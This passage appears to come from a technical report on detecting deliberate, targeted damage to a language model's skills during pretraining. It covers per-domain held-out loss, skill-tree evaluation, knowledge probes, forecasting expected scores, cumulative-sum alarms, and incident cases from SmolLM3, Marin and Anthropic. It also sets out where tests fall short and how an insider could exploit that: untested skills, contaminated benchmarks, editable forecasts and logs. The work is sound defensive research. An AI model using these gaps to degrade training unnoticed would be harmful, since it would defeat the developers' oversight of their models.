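Measuring held-out loss separately for each domain keeps a change in one domain from being diluted in the overall loss, and it needs little text. Paloma has about 100,000 tokens for most domains. Magnusson and colleagues chose that number after finding that the variance of their measurements fell in proportion to the size of the sample.

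The whole set contains 124 million tokens, half for validation and half for final testing. Scoring a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so one pass over the validation half takes as much computation as training on 21 million tokens. A hundred such passes during a run of 10 trillion tokens would add 0.02% to the run's computation. Adding a domain is also easy, since it requires only more text, not questions and answers.

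Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each, changing only the source of the data, to see how it affects performance in each domain. They report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss. The model trained only on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, had a perplexity of 391,171 on papers from the preprint server arXiv. That is a loss of 12.9 nats, worse than the 10.8 it would have scored by treating every token as equally likely. Two other models trained only on web pages had perplexities of 21,652 and 1,409 on code in Max, a programming language for music.

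These gaps were accidental, and filters probably caused them. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that one set of cleaning rules removed some kinds of text completely. Held-out text from the same filtered collection would have had the same gaps.

The arXiv result also shows why loss on a domain is a poor measure of knowledge. The same model had a perplexity of only 14 on another collection of academic papers. The arXiv files contained code for typesetting formulas, and C4's filters favour ordinary English, so the model's problem was at least partly with the format. Someone who saw only the arXiv figure might have concluded that the model knew no science.

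Some dilution remains within each domain because common words dominate the loss. In a 7-billion-parameter model tested on 99 websites, 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss. Averaging the loss only over technical terms would reduce the dilution. The team should also check that the loss tracks the skill it wants to measure. In a preliminary comparison by Magnusson and colleagues, loss on some sources rose and fell with certain test scores, while loss on others moved in the opposite direction.

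A run's curves are quite steady when its data come from varied sources. The differences between the three Paloma models trained on such mixtures hardly changed during training, so a domain that drifted away from the others would be easy to notice. But one of the three had sudden jumps on many sources at its last checkpoint. Its training loss had recently recovered from a small spike, which may explain them. Waiting for a second checkpoint would avoid such a false alarm. Paloma covers only English and code, so a developer has to collect its own texts for every other language.

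#### Maps of weak skills

Benchmark results are often more detailed than the published scores. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly answered 75.1% of questions on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such differences.

The software first has a language model describe, in a phrase, the skill that each question requires. It converts the phrases into lists of numbers, with similar skills getting similar numbers, and uses these to sort the phrases into groups and subgroups. The language model then names each group. The result is a tree with the whole benchmark at the top and narrower skills at each level below.

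At each branch, the software tests whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold $\tau$. If the model answers $k$ of $n$ questions correctly, the probability of a result that low or lower at a true accuracy of $\tau$ is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\,\tau^j (1-\tau)^{n-j}.$$

With 40 questions and a threshold of 60%, this probability falls below 5% only if the model gets 18 or fewer right. The software reports a branch as weak only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are also weak. Otherwise it searches the sub-branches. For example, if a model does well at basic arithmetic but badly at abstract algebra, the software should report a weakness in abstract algebra, not in algebra generally.

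To test the method, Zeng and colleagues chose ten skills in each of two benchmarks and generated artificial results in which a model did worse on those skills. At most report lengths, their method matched these planted weaknesses better than either of two other methods did at any length. The other methods also cost about 8 and 20 times as much in language model use to find 20 weaknesses in MATH.

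To detect sabotage, the team needs to know which skills have become worse, and these may differ from the skills the model is bad at. The tree depends on the questions and not on the model under test, so a team could build it once and compare two checkpoints at every branch, using the paired comparison described earlier. Zeng and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold instead of correcting for the number of branches, so a monitoring team would have to add the correction and the retest described earlier.

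A low score on one branch can also come from a bad test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below much weaker models on one branch. Many requests on that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. Reading the questions is therefore a sensible first step before investigating the training data.

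The method cannot find a weakness in a skill that no question covers. But the finished tree shows what a benchmark contains, so the team can compare it with its list of slices to find the slices that still have no questions.

#### Probes for known facts

A probe can track how well a model learns a few facts over a whole training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk included one among their ten experiments, using four texts about invented people and things. A language model paraphrased each text 10,000 times, and the training software mixed some of the paraphrases into the data. The researchers wrote four questions about each text, so specific that a model that had not been trained on it would almost certainly fail. The probe measured the probability the model assigned to the right answers, averaged over the four texts.

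Every 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens, the software measured the probe and adjusted the data. The target rose linearly from 0 at the start to 0.08 at the end. If the value was more than 5% below the target, the software doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch. If the value was more than 5% above the target, the software halved the number. Because this caused temporary surges, the researchers later limited the size of each change.

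The model learned the facts. The final value was 0.05, and the model answered 25% of the factual questions correctly. The inserted text totaled 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the training data, so about 0.003% was enough for each text. A probe can therefore track knowledge from text that makes up far too little of the data to affect the overall loss.

However, the final value was 38% below the target even though the software had been correcting the data throughout. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the probe "highly noisy" and do not know whether the questions or the control method caused this. The number of inserted tokens also varied about eightfold between stretches, so some of the movement may reflect real changes in the training data. An alarm set at a third below the expected value would have gone off at the end of this healthy run. More questions per text should make a probe steadier.

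A developer could also plant invented facts throughout a data source and test whether the model learns them. If the model never does, it may be training on less of that source than expected. This test takes little effort, but it would not detect corruption in the rest of the source.

The table compares these tests with simply talking to the model.

| Kind of test | Cost | Coverage | Sensitivity |
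|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | High to write, moderate to run | Subjects for which someone has written questions | Drops of about 9 points with 250 questions in a typical paired comparison |
| Held-out loss by domain | Low | Any subject, language or format with enough text | High for missing kinds of text, uncertain for reasoning and for rare facts |
| Skill map | Low once the benchmark exists | Skills already in the benchmark | Depends on the number of questions in each branch |
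| Knowledge probe | Low | A few chosen facts | Can follow very rare facts, but with much noise |
| Conversation | Staff time | Whatever the staff think of trying | Obvious faults only |

It makes sense for most developers to measure held-out loss on every slice with enough text, and to spend the money for test questions on the skills at the top of the list.

### Skills that tests cannot yet show

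As with the early MMLU scores, a test that is too hard for the checkpoint cannot show a lost skill. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, the gap between the two models was 60 points on one-step mathematics problems but only 2.6 points on 11-step problems, where they scored 7.2% and 4.6% and guessing gives 4.3%. A team that tested only the 11-step problems could easily have missed the difference.

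Model size has the same effect. A model with 179 million parameters did badly even on the easiest problems, although it had trained on the same mathematics data as the larger models. If someone had removed those data, a trial run at that size would not have revealed the removal. A test for an important skill should therefore include questions at several levels of difficulty, with some easy enough for an early checkpoint to answer.

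Some skills become visible only in post-training. Hugging Face applied the same fine-tuning to two versions of SmolLM3, one of which had received extra midtraining on worked reasoning. When allowed to reason at length, that version scored nearly three times as high as the other in competition mathematics and programming. If someone had spoiled the reasoning data in midtraining, much of the damage might have appeared only after the fine-tuning.

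The remedy is to fine-tune important checkpoints briefly before testing them, using the same examples and settings every time because changes in either can move the scores. The team should leave out examples that teach the skill under test, as they could repair the damage just before it is measured. Hugging Face's first fine-tuning experiments took 30 to 90 minutes on eight graphics processors. A model 100 times as large would need roughly 400 to 1,200 processor-hours, which is little for a developer that can train such a model.

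### Tests that an insider knows

An insider can read a public benchmark to find out which skills it leaves out. Its answers can also get into the training data, by accident or on purpose, and raise the score without improving the skill. To measure this effect, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions and their answers into training data. Accuracy rose by about one point on questions that appeared four times and by 19 points on questions that appeared 144 times. The effect was stronger in larger models. A 19-point increase would hide most of the drops that a developer should worry about.

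The usual remedy is a private test set that changes over time. A separate team writes the questions, and the people who handle the training data see neither the questions nor the list of subjects. This secrecy also limits who can do routine checks. Hugging Face advises developers to search their training data for passages that match the tests. Whoever runs that search needs access to both the data and the tests, so for a private set, the test team has to run it.

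Writing the questions takes the most work. A suite with 250 questions on each of 200 slices has 50,000 questions. If an expert needs half an hour to write and check one, that is 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of work for one person. Replacing a quarter of the questions every year would take three and a half people working full time.

Changing the questions also makes scores less comparable, since a new set may be slightly harder than the old one. The team can solve most of this problem by running the new questions on saved older checkpoints and comparing the answers question by question.

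Part of a private test set can come from material that costs less than expert-written questions. In some areas, programs can generate as many problems as the team needs. Bordt and Pawelczyk used about 8,000 new ones for each level of difficulty. To measure held-out loss, the team can collect recent text that nobody has used before. The team then needs expert questions mainly for valuable skills that neither generated problems nor collected text can measure.

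### Two accidents that the tests did not catch

The SmolLM3 team found a fault much like targeted degradation in its post-training data. In its first fine-tuning experiments, the test scores looked fine, but the model ignored system messages. When team members told it to act like a pirate, it responded as usual. A bug in the team's code had deleted the system message from every training example.

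Nearly two thirds of the examples in the full mixture came from a collection designed to teach the model to play the roles that system messages describe. The bug removed those messages, so the model was trained on conversations in many different characters with no explanation for them, and it tended to change character mid-conversation. Fixing the bug "had no impact on the evals", according to Hugging Face. The suite included a 541-prompt test of instruction following, but evidently nothing that depended on system messages.

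The team found the fault only because it regularly chats with intermediate versions of its models. It had found an earlier fault the same way, when a model trained on a dataset with too much science answered "How are you?" with equations. Chatting works well for faults that any user would notice, but it would not reveal a loss of organic chemistry unless one of the people chatting was a chemist. A developer should therefore invite specialists from the fields at the top of its list.

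Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some answers from its Claude models worse in August and early September of that year. All three arose in serving (running the finished model for users), not in training. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was an error in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, and it sometimes excluded the most probable next word from the model's options.

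The first fault began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Even if all of those requests had failed, the score on a test sent through the same servers would have dropped by less than one point. The share grew after a routine change on 29 August and peaked at 16% two days later. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate in late August and deployed the first fixes in early September.

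Anthropic says that its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the overlapping faults produced contradictory reports. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and decided to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

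A similar case occurred in April 2026, again outside training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction the company added to make its programming assistant keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop that the earlier tests had missed.

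Users gave the first warning in both Anthropic cases. An intermediate checkpoint has no users, so during training the developer's staff have to take their place. The serving faults were intermittent, so they were harder to find than a skill missing from the weights should be.

### Trying the suite on known damage

A developer can test its suite by running it on models with known gaps, and several public sets of models are suitable. *Deep Ignorance* supplies models trained with and without a field of biology. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released the model from their ten experiments, which can be compared with the original. The original serves as the damaged model because it never saw the synthetic mathematics. The Paloma models have gaps caused by filters.

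*DataDecide* (2025) offers the widest choice, with models trained on 25 collections of text, some of which differ in their mixture of sources or in their filters. The models range over 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, and have more than 30,000 checkpoints. Two neighbouring checkpoints from one of these runs make a healthy pair. The trial needs healthy pairs as much as damaged ones, because a suite that raised an alarm every time would find all the damage but couldn't tell damaged pairs from healthy ones.

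The trial has to be blind. Somebody who did not design the suite chooses the pairs, removes the model names and decides which pairs are healthy. The testers then write down whether they think a skill is missing and which one. Naming the wrong skill counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Whoever chooses the pairs should include gaps that the suite's designers may not have thought of, or the trial will only test for gaps they already expected.

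Testing the suite on only a few pairs leaves its error rates uncertain. If it detects the damage in all 10 pairs tested, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it detects the damage in 30 out of 30, that limit falls to about 10%. The same calculation applies to false alarms on healthy pairs.

Before paying for these runs, the team can simulate damage in stored test results, as Zeng and colleagues did. The team marks some correct answers on one subject as wrong and checks whether the alarm goes off. This costs almost nothing and shows whether the thresholds work. It cannot reveal a missing test, because the team can only change answers to questions it already has.

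Each miss in the full trial needs an explanation. If no test covered the skill, the team has to add one. If a test covered it but the score fell by less than the alarm threshold, more questions or a less noisy metric may help. A suite may also do worse in the trial than it would on a large model, because most of the public models are too small to have learned the harder skills. For those skills, the developer would have to train its own pair of larger models, one with the data in question and one without.

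## Knowing what score to expect, and tracing a shortfall

A skill can be damaged without its test score falling. Scores on most tests rise during training, so a model trained on much less chemistry text may still improve at chemistry, only more slowly. Suppose a model's score on a chemistry test would normally rise from 40% at 2 trillion tokens to 60% at 10 trillion. If someone removes most of the chemistry text at 2 trillion, the score might still reach 48%, because the model learns some chemistry from other sources and gets better at reading the questions. An alarm that looks for drops between neighbouring checkpoints would never go off, even though the model would finish 12 points below the expected score.

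To notice this, the team needs an expected score for each stage of the run. That expectation has an error of its own. If the test has a standard error of $s$ and the forecast has one of $e$, and the two are independent, then at the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power

$$\text{minimum detectable shortfall} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}.$$

With a test error of 1 point, the smallest shortfall the team could detect is 2.8 points if the forecast is perfect, 6.3 points if the forecast error is 2 points, and 14 points if it is 5. Adding questions reduces only $s$, so beyond some point a better forecast helps more than a longer test.

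### How Hugging Face found the fault in SmolLM3

Hugging Face caught slow progress while training SmolLM3, its 3-billion-parameter model. The run used 384 GPUs and was due to cover 11 trillion tokens. After early trouble with storage and data loading, it went smoothly for two days. The loss and test scores were improving, and nothing in the logs looked wrong.

At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared the new model's scores with those of its previous model, SmolLM2, whose intermediate checkpoints it still had. SmolLM2 had scored better at the same point in training, even though it has only 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on a weaker data mixture.

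Hugging Face had already tested its architecture and data changes in trial runs of 100 billion tokens. That left a few differences in the training software, the most obvious being tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights across several chips. SmolLM3 had to be split across two chips, while SmolLM2 had fitted on one.

The team then trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters, using SmolLM3's architecture, data and settings. One used tensor parallelism and the other did not. The one with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower test scores, so the fault had to be in the tensor parallelism. The team compared the weights and found the cause. The chips that shared a layer had all started their random number generators from the same seed, so their parts of the layer began with correlated weights instead of independent ones.

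The team fixed this by adding each chip's number within its group to the seed. The two versions then matched in loss and test scores. As a further check, the team trained the SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 recipes at 3 billion parameters each. The larger SmolLM2 beat the original, and SmolLM3 beat both, as expected.

All this took one day from the discovery of the gap. Hugging Face then restarted the run from the beginning and gave up a trillion tokens of training. It expected the faulty model to end up about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

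The loss curve had looked fine mainly because the team had nothing suitable to compare it with. SmolLM3 and SmolLM2 used different tokenizers, so their losses per token were not comparable. The loss did reveal the fault in the paired runs, where everything else was equal. The earlier trial runs had not exposed it because they also used tensor parallelism, so each trial compared two models with the same flaw.

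This accident slowed the learning of everything. A saboteur who had removed only one subject would have left a model that beat SmolLM2 on nearly every test, and even its score in that subject might not have fallen below SmolLM2's. If the old model scored 50% and the new one should have scored 58%, a damaged score of 51% would still look like progress. A better reference is a model of the new size trained with the old recipe, which Hugging Face trained only as a final check, because it accounts for the increase in size.

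### A narrower shortfall at Marin

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model had a problem that looked more like targeted degradation. After a first attempt at midtraining, the model compared well with other open models on most tests, but it scored 54.7% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison.

The score looked much more reasonable when the questions were in a different format, and Marin traced the difference to leaked test questions in a collection of mathematical text. The team had changed its software to leave out the file that contained them, but the cluster still held an older copy of the dataset. Leaked answers normally raise a score, but these copies lacked the marked-up calculations that appear in the standard version of the test. The model had learned to give those calculations such a low probability that it did worse when the prompt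 contained them.

The same run had a second fault near step 190,000, when the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there while the validation loss did not change. If the model had become unstable, both should have moved, so the team concluded that the data had shifted. The team's shuffling method could place related texts close together.

The Marin team went back to the checkpoint at step 160,000 and repeated midtraining with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematical text. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that this second attempt was smooth. The model's GSM8K score rose to 69.1%, still below the other models, and the team thinks its weakness in mathematics may have further causes.

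The score on the programming test HumanEval also rose, from 29.3% to 42.7%, though part of the gain may come from Python code that the team added during the second attempt. The first score had not looked suspicious because the four models from other developers scored between 17.6% and 59.2%. Finished models with different training recipes are a poor reference for programming, since a loss of 13 points could easily pass for an ordinary difference between developers.

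### Where the expected score can come from

The previous model's saved checkpoints are the most direct reference, because the team can run its current tests on them. Each checkpoint has to be compared with one from the same stage of the new run, since scores can change quickly when the learning rate falls and better data come in. The two training recipes also have to be similar. Marin at first took some comfort from seeing that its 32-billion-parameter run was far ahead of its earlier 8-billion-parameter run at the same amount of computation. But Marin had changed most of the data and used much larger batches, so the lead was weak evidence that the run was healthy. Its loss later became unstable, as described earlier.

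Smaller models trained on the new data avoid the difference in recipe, but somebody has to extrapolate their scores to the full size. A common method has two steps. The first predicts the large model's loss, as in the forecasts of the overall loss described earlier. The second converts that loss, $\ell$, into an accuracy, $y$, with an S-shaped curve,

$$y = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(\ell - L_0)}} + b.$$

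The constant $b$ is roughly the score from guessing, $a + b$ is the curve's upper limit, and $L_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them. The constant $k$ is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls.

Heineman and colleagues used a method of this kind to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. On several tests, including MMLU and TriviaQA, the predictions were off by about 2 to 3% of the score, which is 1.2 to 1.8 points for a score of 60%. Forecasts from models with at most about a billion parameters were much worse for mathematics and programming. The table gives the errors of these forecasts as a percentage of the true value, both for the usual score and for bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts the correct answer.

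| Test | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| HumanEval | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Minerva MATH | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| MBPP | 23.6 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | 38.6 | 5.9 |
| Average score over all 30 tests | 2.3 | 0.4 |

If a model should score 60% on GSM8K, an error of 38.6% is 23 points, so a forecast this inaccurate could not show that anything was wrong with the model's arithmetic. The errors for bits per byte are mostly far smaller, but they are not directly comparable because a small change in bits per byte can mean a large change in accuracy. The average over all tests is easy to predict, but this doesn't help with a single skill.

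#### How often forecasts fail

Scores on many tests don't follow a curve that can be extrapolated. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a predictable curve in one set of experiments but not in another, which gave the models fewer answer options.

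*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more favourable result when predicting accuracy directly from the amount of computation. The average error was below 3 points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. The fit left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, so it provides little evidence about skills that smaller models have hardly begun to learn.

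Reference runs can also be too small to predict the full run's score. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) examines tests in which the model has to write out a solution. The constants in its compute-based law were stable only over the last 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the data, which suggests that runs with less than about a thirtieth to a three-hundredth of the full run's compute are unreliable for predicting its score. A law based on the probability the model assigns to a known correct solution was stable over about five orders of magnitude.

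Very small runs also need careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for the loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. A badly tuned reference run scores too low, so a team that extrapolates from it may expect too little of the full model and overlook real damage.

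#### Forecasting from the start of the run

A team can also extrapolate the run's own early scores. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's training to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run.

Their method has the model read solutions from an expert or a stronger model and measures how well it predicts each next token. One such measure is how often the right token is among the model's five most likely choices, with some tokens weighted more heavily. The method picks whichever of 80 measures extrapolates best over the early checkpoints, then converts it into accuracy. The average error over ten tests was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss and 5.5 for one from the number of steps.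 The error was 0.1 points on MMLU and 6.9 on OpenBookQA, a science test. None of the ten was a dedicated test of mathematics or programming, although MMLU includes some questions on both.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a small neural network trained on records of public training runs. Given the first 20% of a run, the network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points. S-shaped curves had an average error of 3.6 points, even though they used the true losses from later in the run. The network also predicts a range for each score, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which contained the true score 77.6% of the time, close to the intended 80%.

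Such a range is useful for setting alarms, but it is too narrow to use alone. About a tenth of healthy scores should fall below the lower limit, which is six or seven of the 66 tasks at any checkpoint, so the team would still need the correction described earlier for running many tests.

Neither method can reliably find damage that began before the forecast did. If a subject is missing from the start of training, the early scores already reflect this, and the forecast extrapolates from them. These methods are best suited to finding a change during the run, while comparison with a predecessor or an independent reference run is better for finding damage present from the start.

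#### Comparing skills with one another

Some forecast errors affect all tests alike, for example when a run is slightly better or worse than expected overall. The team can remove much of this shared error by comparing the shortfall on one test with the average shortfall on the others. If $s_i$ is the score on test $i$, $\hat{s}_i$ is the expected score and there are $T$ tests, the difference is

$$g_i = (s_i - \hat{s}_i) - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j \neq i}(s_j - \hat{s}_j).$$

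If a software fault lowers every score by 5 points, every $g_i$ is zero. If chemistry alone falls 8 points short, its $g_i$ is −8 and the rest are slightly above zero. The measure therefore separates a narrow fault from a broad one, but the team should also check the average shortfall to catch broad faults.

The expected gap between two skills may change with scale. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models to study how gaps between kinds of test text change with scale (*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*). A developer could use the same approach to predict the gap between skills such as chemistry and physics at full size.

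### When the reference is no help

A reference run can't help detect damage that it shares with the current run. Smaller runs on the same tampered data will also be poor at chemistry, and a scaling law fitted to them will correctly predict a poor score for the large model, so the score will not look like a shortfall. The SmolLM3 trial runs failed to expose the seed fault for the same reason. At least one reference run should therefore use data that the people preparing the current run cannot change, such as a sealed copy from an earlier project.

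The expected scores need the same protection, because an insider who can revise them after the run starts can explain away any shortfall. The team should therefore record them before the run. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes how Marin did this for the loss of a model with 129 billion parameters. A developer could do the same for the score on each skill, including an expected range.

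With a new recipe, no earlier run is close enough to serve as a guide. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, the S-shaped curves had about four times as much error on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models and other forecasters predict the rest of 682 real training runs from the first 20%. When they gave one language model the complete curves of three related runs, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. Without runs from the same series of experiments, the score of a forecaster trained on past runs fell from 0.79 to 0.28, on a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast.

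Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a forecaster could warn of runs that were about to fail. When they allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best of the ordinary monitors caught 41% of the failures. Their experiments cover losses and rewards but not scores for single skills, which may be even harder to forecast.

#### Planned changes

Developers also change scores on single skills, either on purpose or as a side effect of another change they wanted. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the model's announcement post, gives the planned data mixture for each stage of pretraining. Mathematics rose from 3% to 10% and then 13% of the data, and code from 12% to 15% and then 24%, while web text fell from 85% to 63%. A forecast that ignored these changes would be too low for mathematics and perhaps too high elsewhere. In trial runs, a mixture with 25% code had clearly hurt scores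 on English tests.

Later, the team accidentally made SmolLM3 worse at handling long documents while its other scores improved. They traced this to a training stage that taught the model to reason, and noted that a later stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, used examples of at most 24,000 tokens. They recovered the skill by averaging the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint, which made up 10% of the average.

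The best way to avoid confusion is to measure a planned change's effect before making it. To test new data, Hugging Face trained a checkpoint from around 7 trillion tokens on another 50 billion, less than half a percent of the full run. The data was, for example, 40% from the old mixture and 60% from a new mathematics collection. This gives an expected score for each skill after the change, although a short trial may miss effects that build up slowly.

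A written description of a code change can also help predict its effect on the loss. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect after the first 20% of the run, the part shown to forecasters. Given a description of the change, two language models picked the better run in all 36 pairs. One predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the actual increase was 0.116.

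### From a low score to its cause

When a score is well below the expected range, the team can proceed as follows.

1. Repeat the test on the same checkpoint with new questions and a second prompt format, and read some of the wrong answers. At Marin, a change of format was enough to show that the model had not lost most of its arithmetic.

2. Check whether the shortfall is broad or narrow, and whether the held-out loss is also worse than expected. If most scores and the loss are worse, the training software or its settings are the first suspects. If one skill is low and the loss is on course, the data are more likely. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal skills as long as their pretraining data are the same. A model that matches its reference in loss but not in chemistry has therefore probably learned from different data.

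3. Run the test on older checkpoints to find when the shortfall began, and compare that point with the dates of restarts, software updates and changes in the mixture.

4. List every difference from the reference run and mark the ones that someone has tested. If a planned change should have cost 2 points and the score is 10 points low, the plan leaves 8 points unexplained.

5. Train two short branches from a checkpoint before the shortfall began, with only the suspected item different. For suspect data, one branch gets a trusted copy. If the damage goes back to the first step, train a pair of smaller models from scratch, as Hugging Face did, but make them large enough to learn the skill.

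6. Find out who made the responsible change, when, and for what stated reason, using the records of the code and the training data.

The first five steps can identify what caused a shortfall, but not whether anyone intended it. A planned change should have an approval that predates it. A bug usually has an ordinary history that others can check, like the outdated copy of the dataset at Marin. A change is more suspicious if it affected one valuable subject, bypassed review and came with edits to the logs. Even then, the evidence may be inconclusive.

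For this reason, the team should save the suspect data, code and logs before correcting anything, and someone who had no part in preparing the data should lead the investigation. The team can make the repair before it knows whether the fault was deliberate.

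## How often to evaluate, and what late detection costs

A developer that finds a damaged skill has to repeat or repair part of the training, and the amount depends largely on how long the damage went unnoticed. Detection delay is the amount of training that passes between the start of the damage and the alarm. A simple estimate is

$$\text{detection delay} = \text{interval between evaluations} \times \text{evaluations needed to raise an alarm}.$$

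If every evaluation has the same probability $p$ of flagging the damage, and the results are independent, the average number needed is $1/p$.

In a run of 10 trillion tokens with an evaluation every 100 billion, a test with a 30% chance of flagging the damage each time takes 3.3 evaluations on average to catch it. That is a delay of 330 billion tokens, or 3.3% of the run. A test with a 10% chance takes ten evaluations on average, or a trillion tokens, which is 10% of the run. Roughly one time in ten, though, the better test takes seven or more evaluations and the worse one takes 22 or more.

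### Why the same questions give less than independent results

Most teams run the same questions on every checkpoint. *ZGCM-1* (2026), for example, describes monitoring a model's pretraining with a fixed suite that covers knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding and a few other skills. Reusing the questions makes scores comparable across checkpoints, but any skill they miss goes untested every time.

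Suppose that half of the possible question sets test the lost knowledge often and detect the damage 55% of the time, while the other half hardly test it and detect the damage 5% of the time. A tester who doesn't know which kind of set they have still has a 30% chance of detecting the damage at the first evaluation. But the average wait rises from 3.3 evaluations to 11, because detection with the poor sets takes 20 on average. In the 10-trillion-token run, 11 evaluations span 1.1 trillion tokens. Replacing some of the questions at each evaluation shortens the wait.

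The estimate also assumes that the damage is the same size from the start. If someone removes some of the training data on a subject, the gap opens gradually, so early evaluations have almost no chance of catching it and the delay is longer than the $1/p$ calculated from the final gap.

### Adding up small shortfalls

An alarm that looks at one score at a time throws away most of the evidence of slow damage. Eight mediocre results in a row are suspicious even if none of them would be on its own. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up. At evaluation $t$, let $s_t$ be the score, $\hat{s}_t$ the expected score and $\sigma$ the standard error of the difference. The chart then tracks

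$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{\hat{s}_t - s_t}{\sigma} - k\right), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is the shortfall that the chart forgives each time, usually half of the smallest shortfall worth catching. The sum cannot go below zero, so a long stretch of good scores doesn't build up credit that would hide later damage.

Suppose $k$ is 0.5, $h$ is 4, and eight evaluations come in 1.2, 0.4, 1.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 0.7 and 1.3 standard errors below expectation. The running sum is 0.7, 0.6, 1.7, 2.1, 2.7, 3.7, 3.9 and 4.7, so the alarm goes off at the eighth evaluation. No single score was low enough to cross the usual one-sided threshold of 1.64 standard errors.

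A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table shows approximate averages for $k = 0.5$ and a skill that stays one standard error below its expected score. The last column is for an alarm based only on the latest score, with the same false alarm rate.

| Threshold $h$ | Healthy evaluations per false alarm | Evaluations to catch the damage | Same, judging each score alone |
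|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 336 | 8 | 25 |
| 5 | 930 | 10 | 52 |

For a suite with many slices, a higher threshold is worth the longer delay. With 200 slices and 100 evaluations, a healthy run produces 20,000 results. Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 would cut the false alarms over that run from about 60 to about one, and would double the average delay from 8 evaluations to 16.

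The chart is slightly slower than the single-score alarm to detect a sudden large drop. If a skill falls by three standard errors at once, the chart with a threshold of 4 needs 2.2 evaluations on average and the alarm needs 1.7. Running both takes no extra testing, but their false alarms add up.

The chart's weak point is that the expected score is a forecast. Forecast errors add up just as real damage does, so if the forecast is one standard error too high, the chart will flag a healthy run after about eight evaluations. A team worried about damage that starts mid-run can remove any constant error by measuring the average shortfall in the first part of the run and subtracting it from later shortfalls. This also removes the evidence of damage present from the start. To detect that damage, the allowance $k$ has to be at least as large as the plausible forecast error, which means the chart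 can catch only bigger shortfalls.

### More tests or larger ones

With a fixed number of questions, a team can run small tests often or large tests rarely. Suppose it can ask 10,000 questions about one skill per trillion training tokens, accuracy drops from an expected 60% to 57%, and the team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per trillion tokens. The table assumes that the team judges each score on its own and that the damage begins just after a test.

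| Questions per test | Interval (tokens) | Chance of an alarm at each test | Average delay (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 billion | 2% | 1.25 trillion |
| 1,000 | 100 billion | 26% | 380 billion |
| 2,500 | 250 billion | 79% | 315 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | Almost 100% | 1 trillion |

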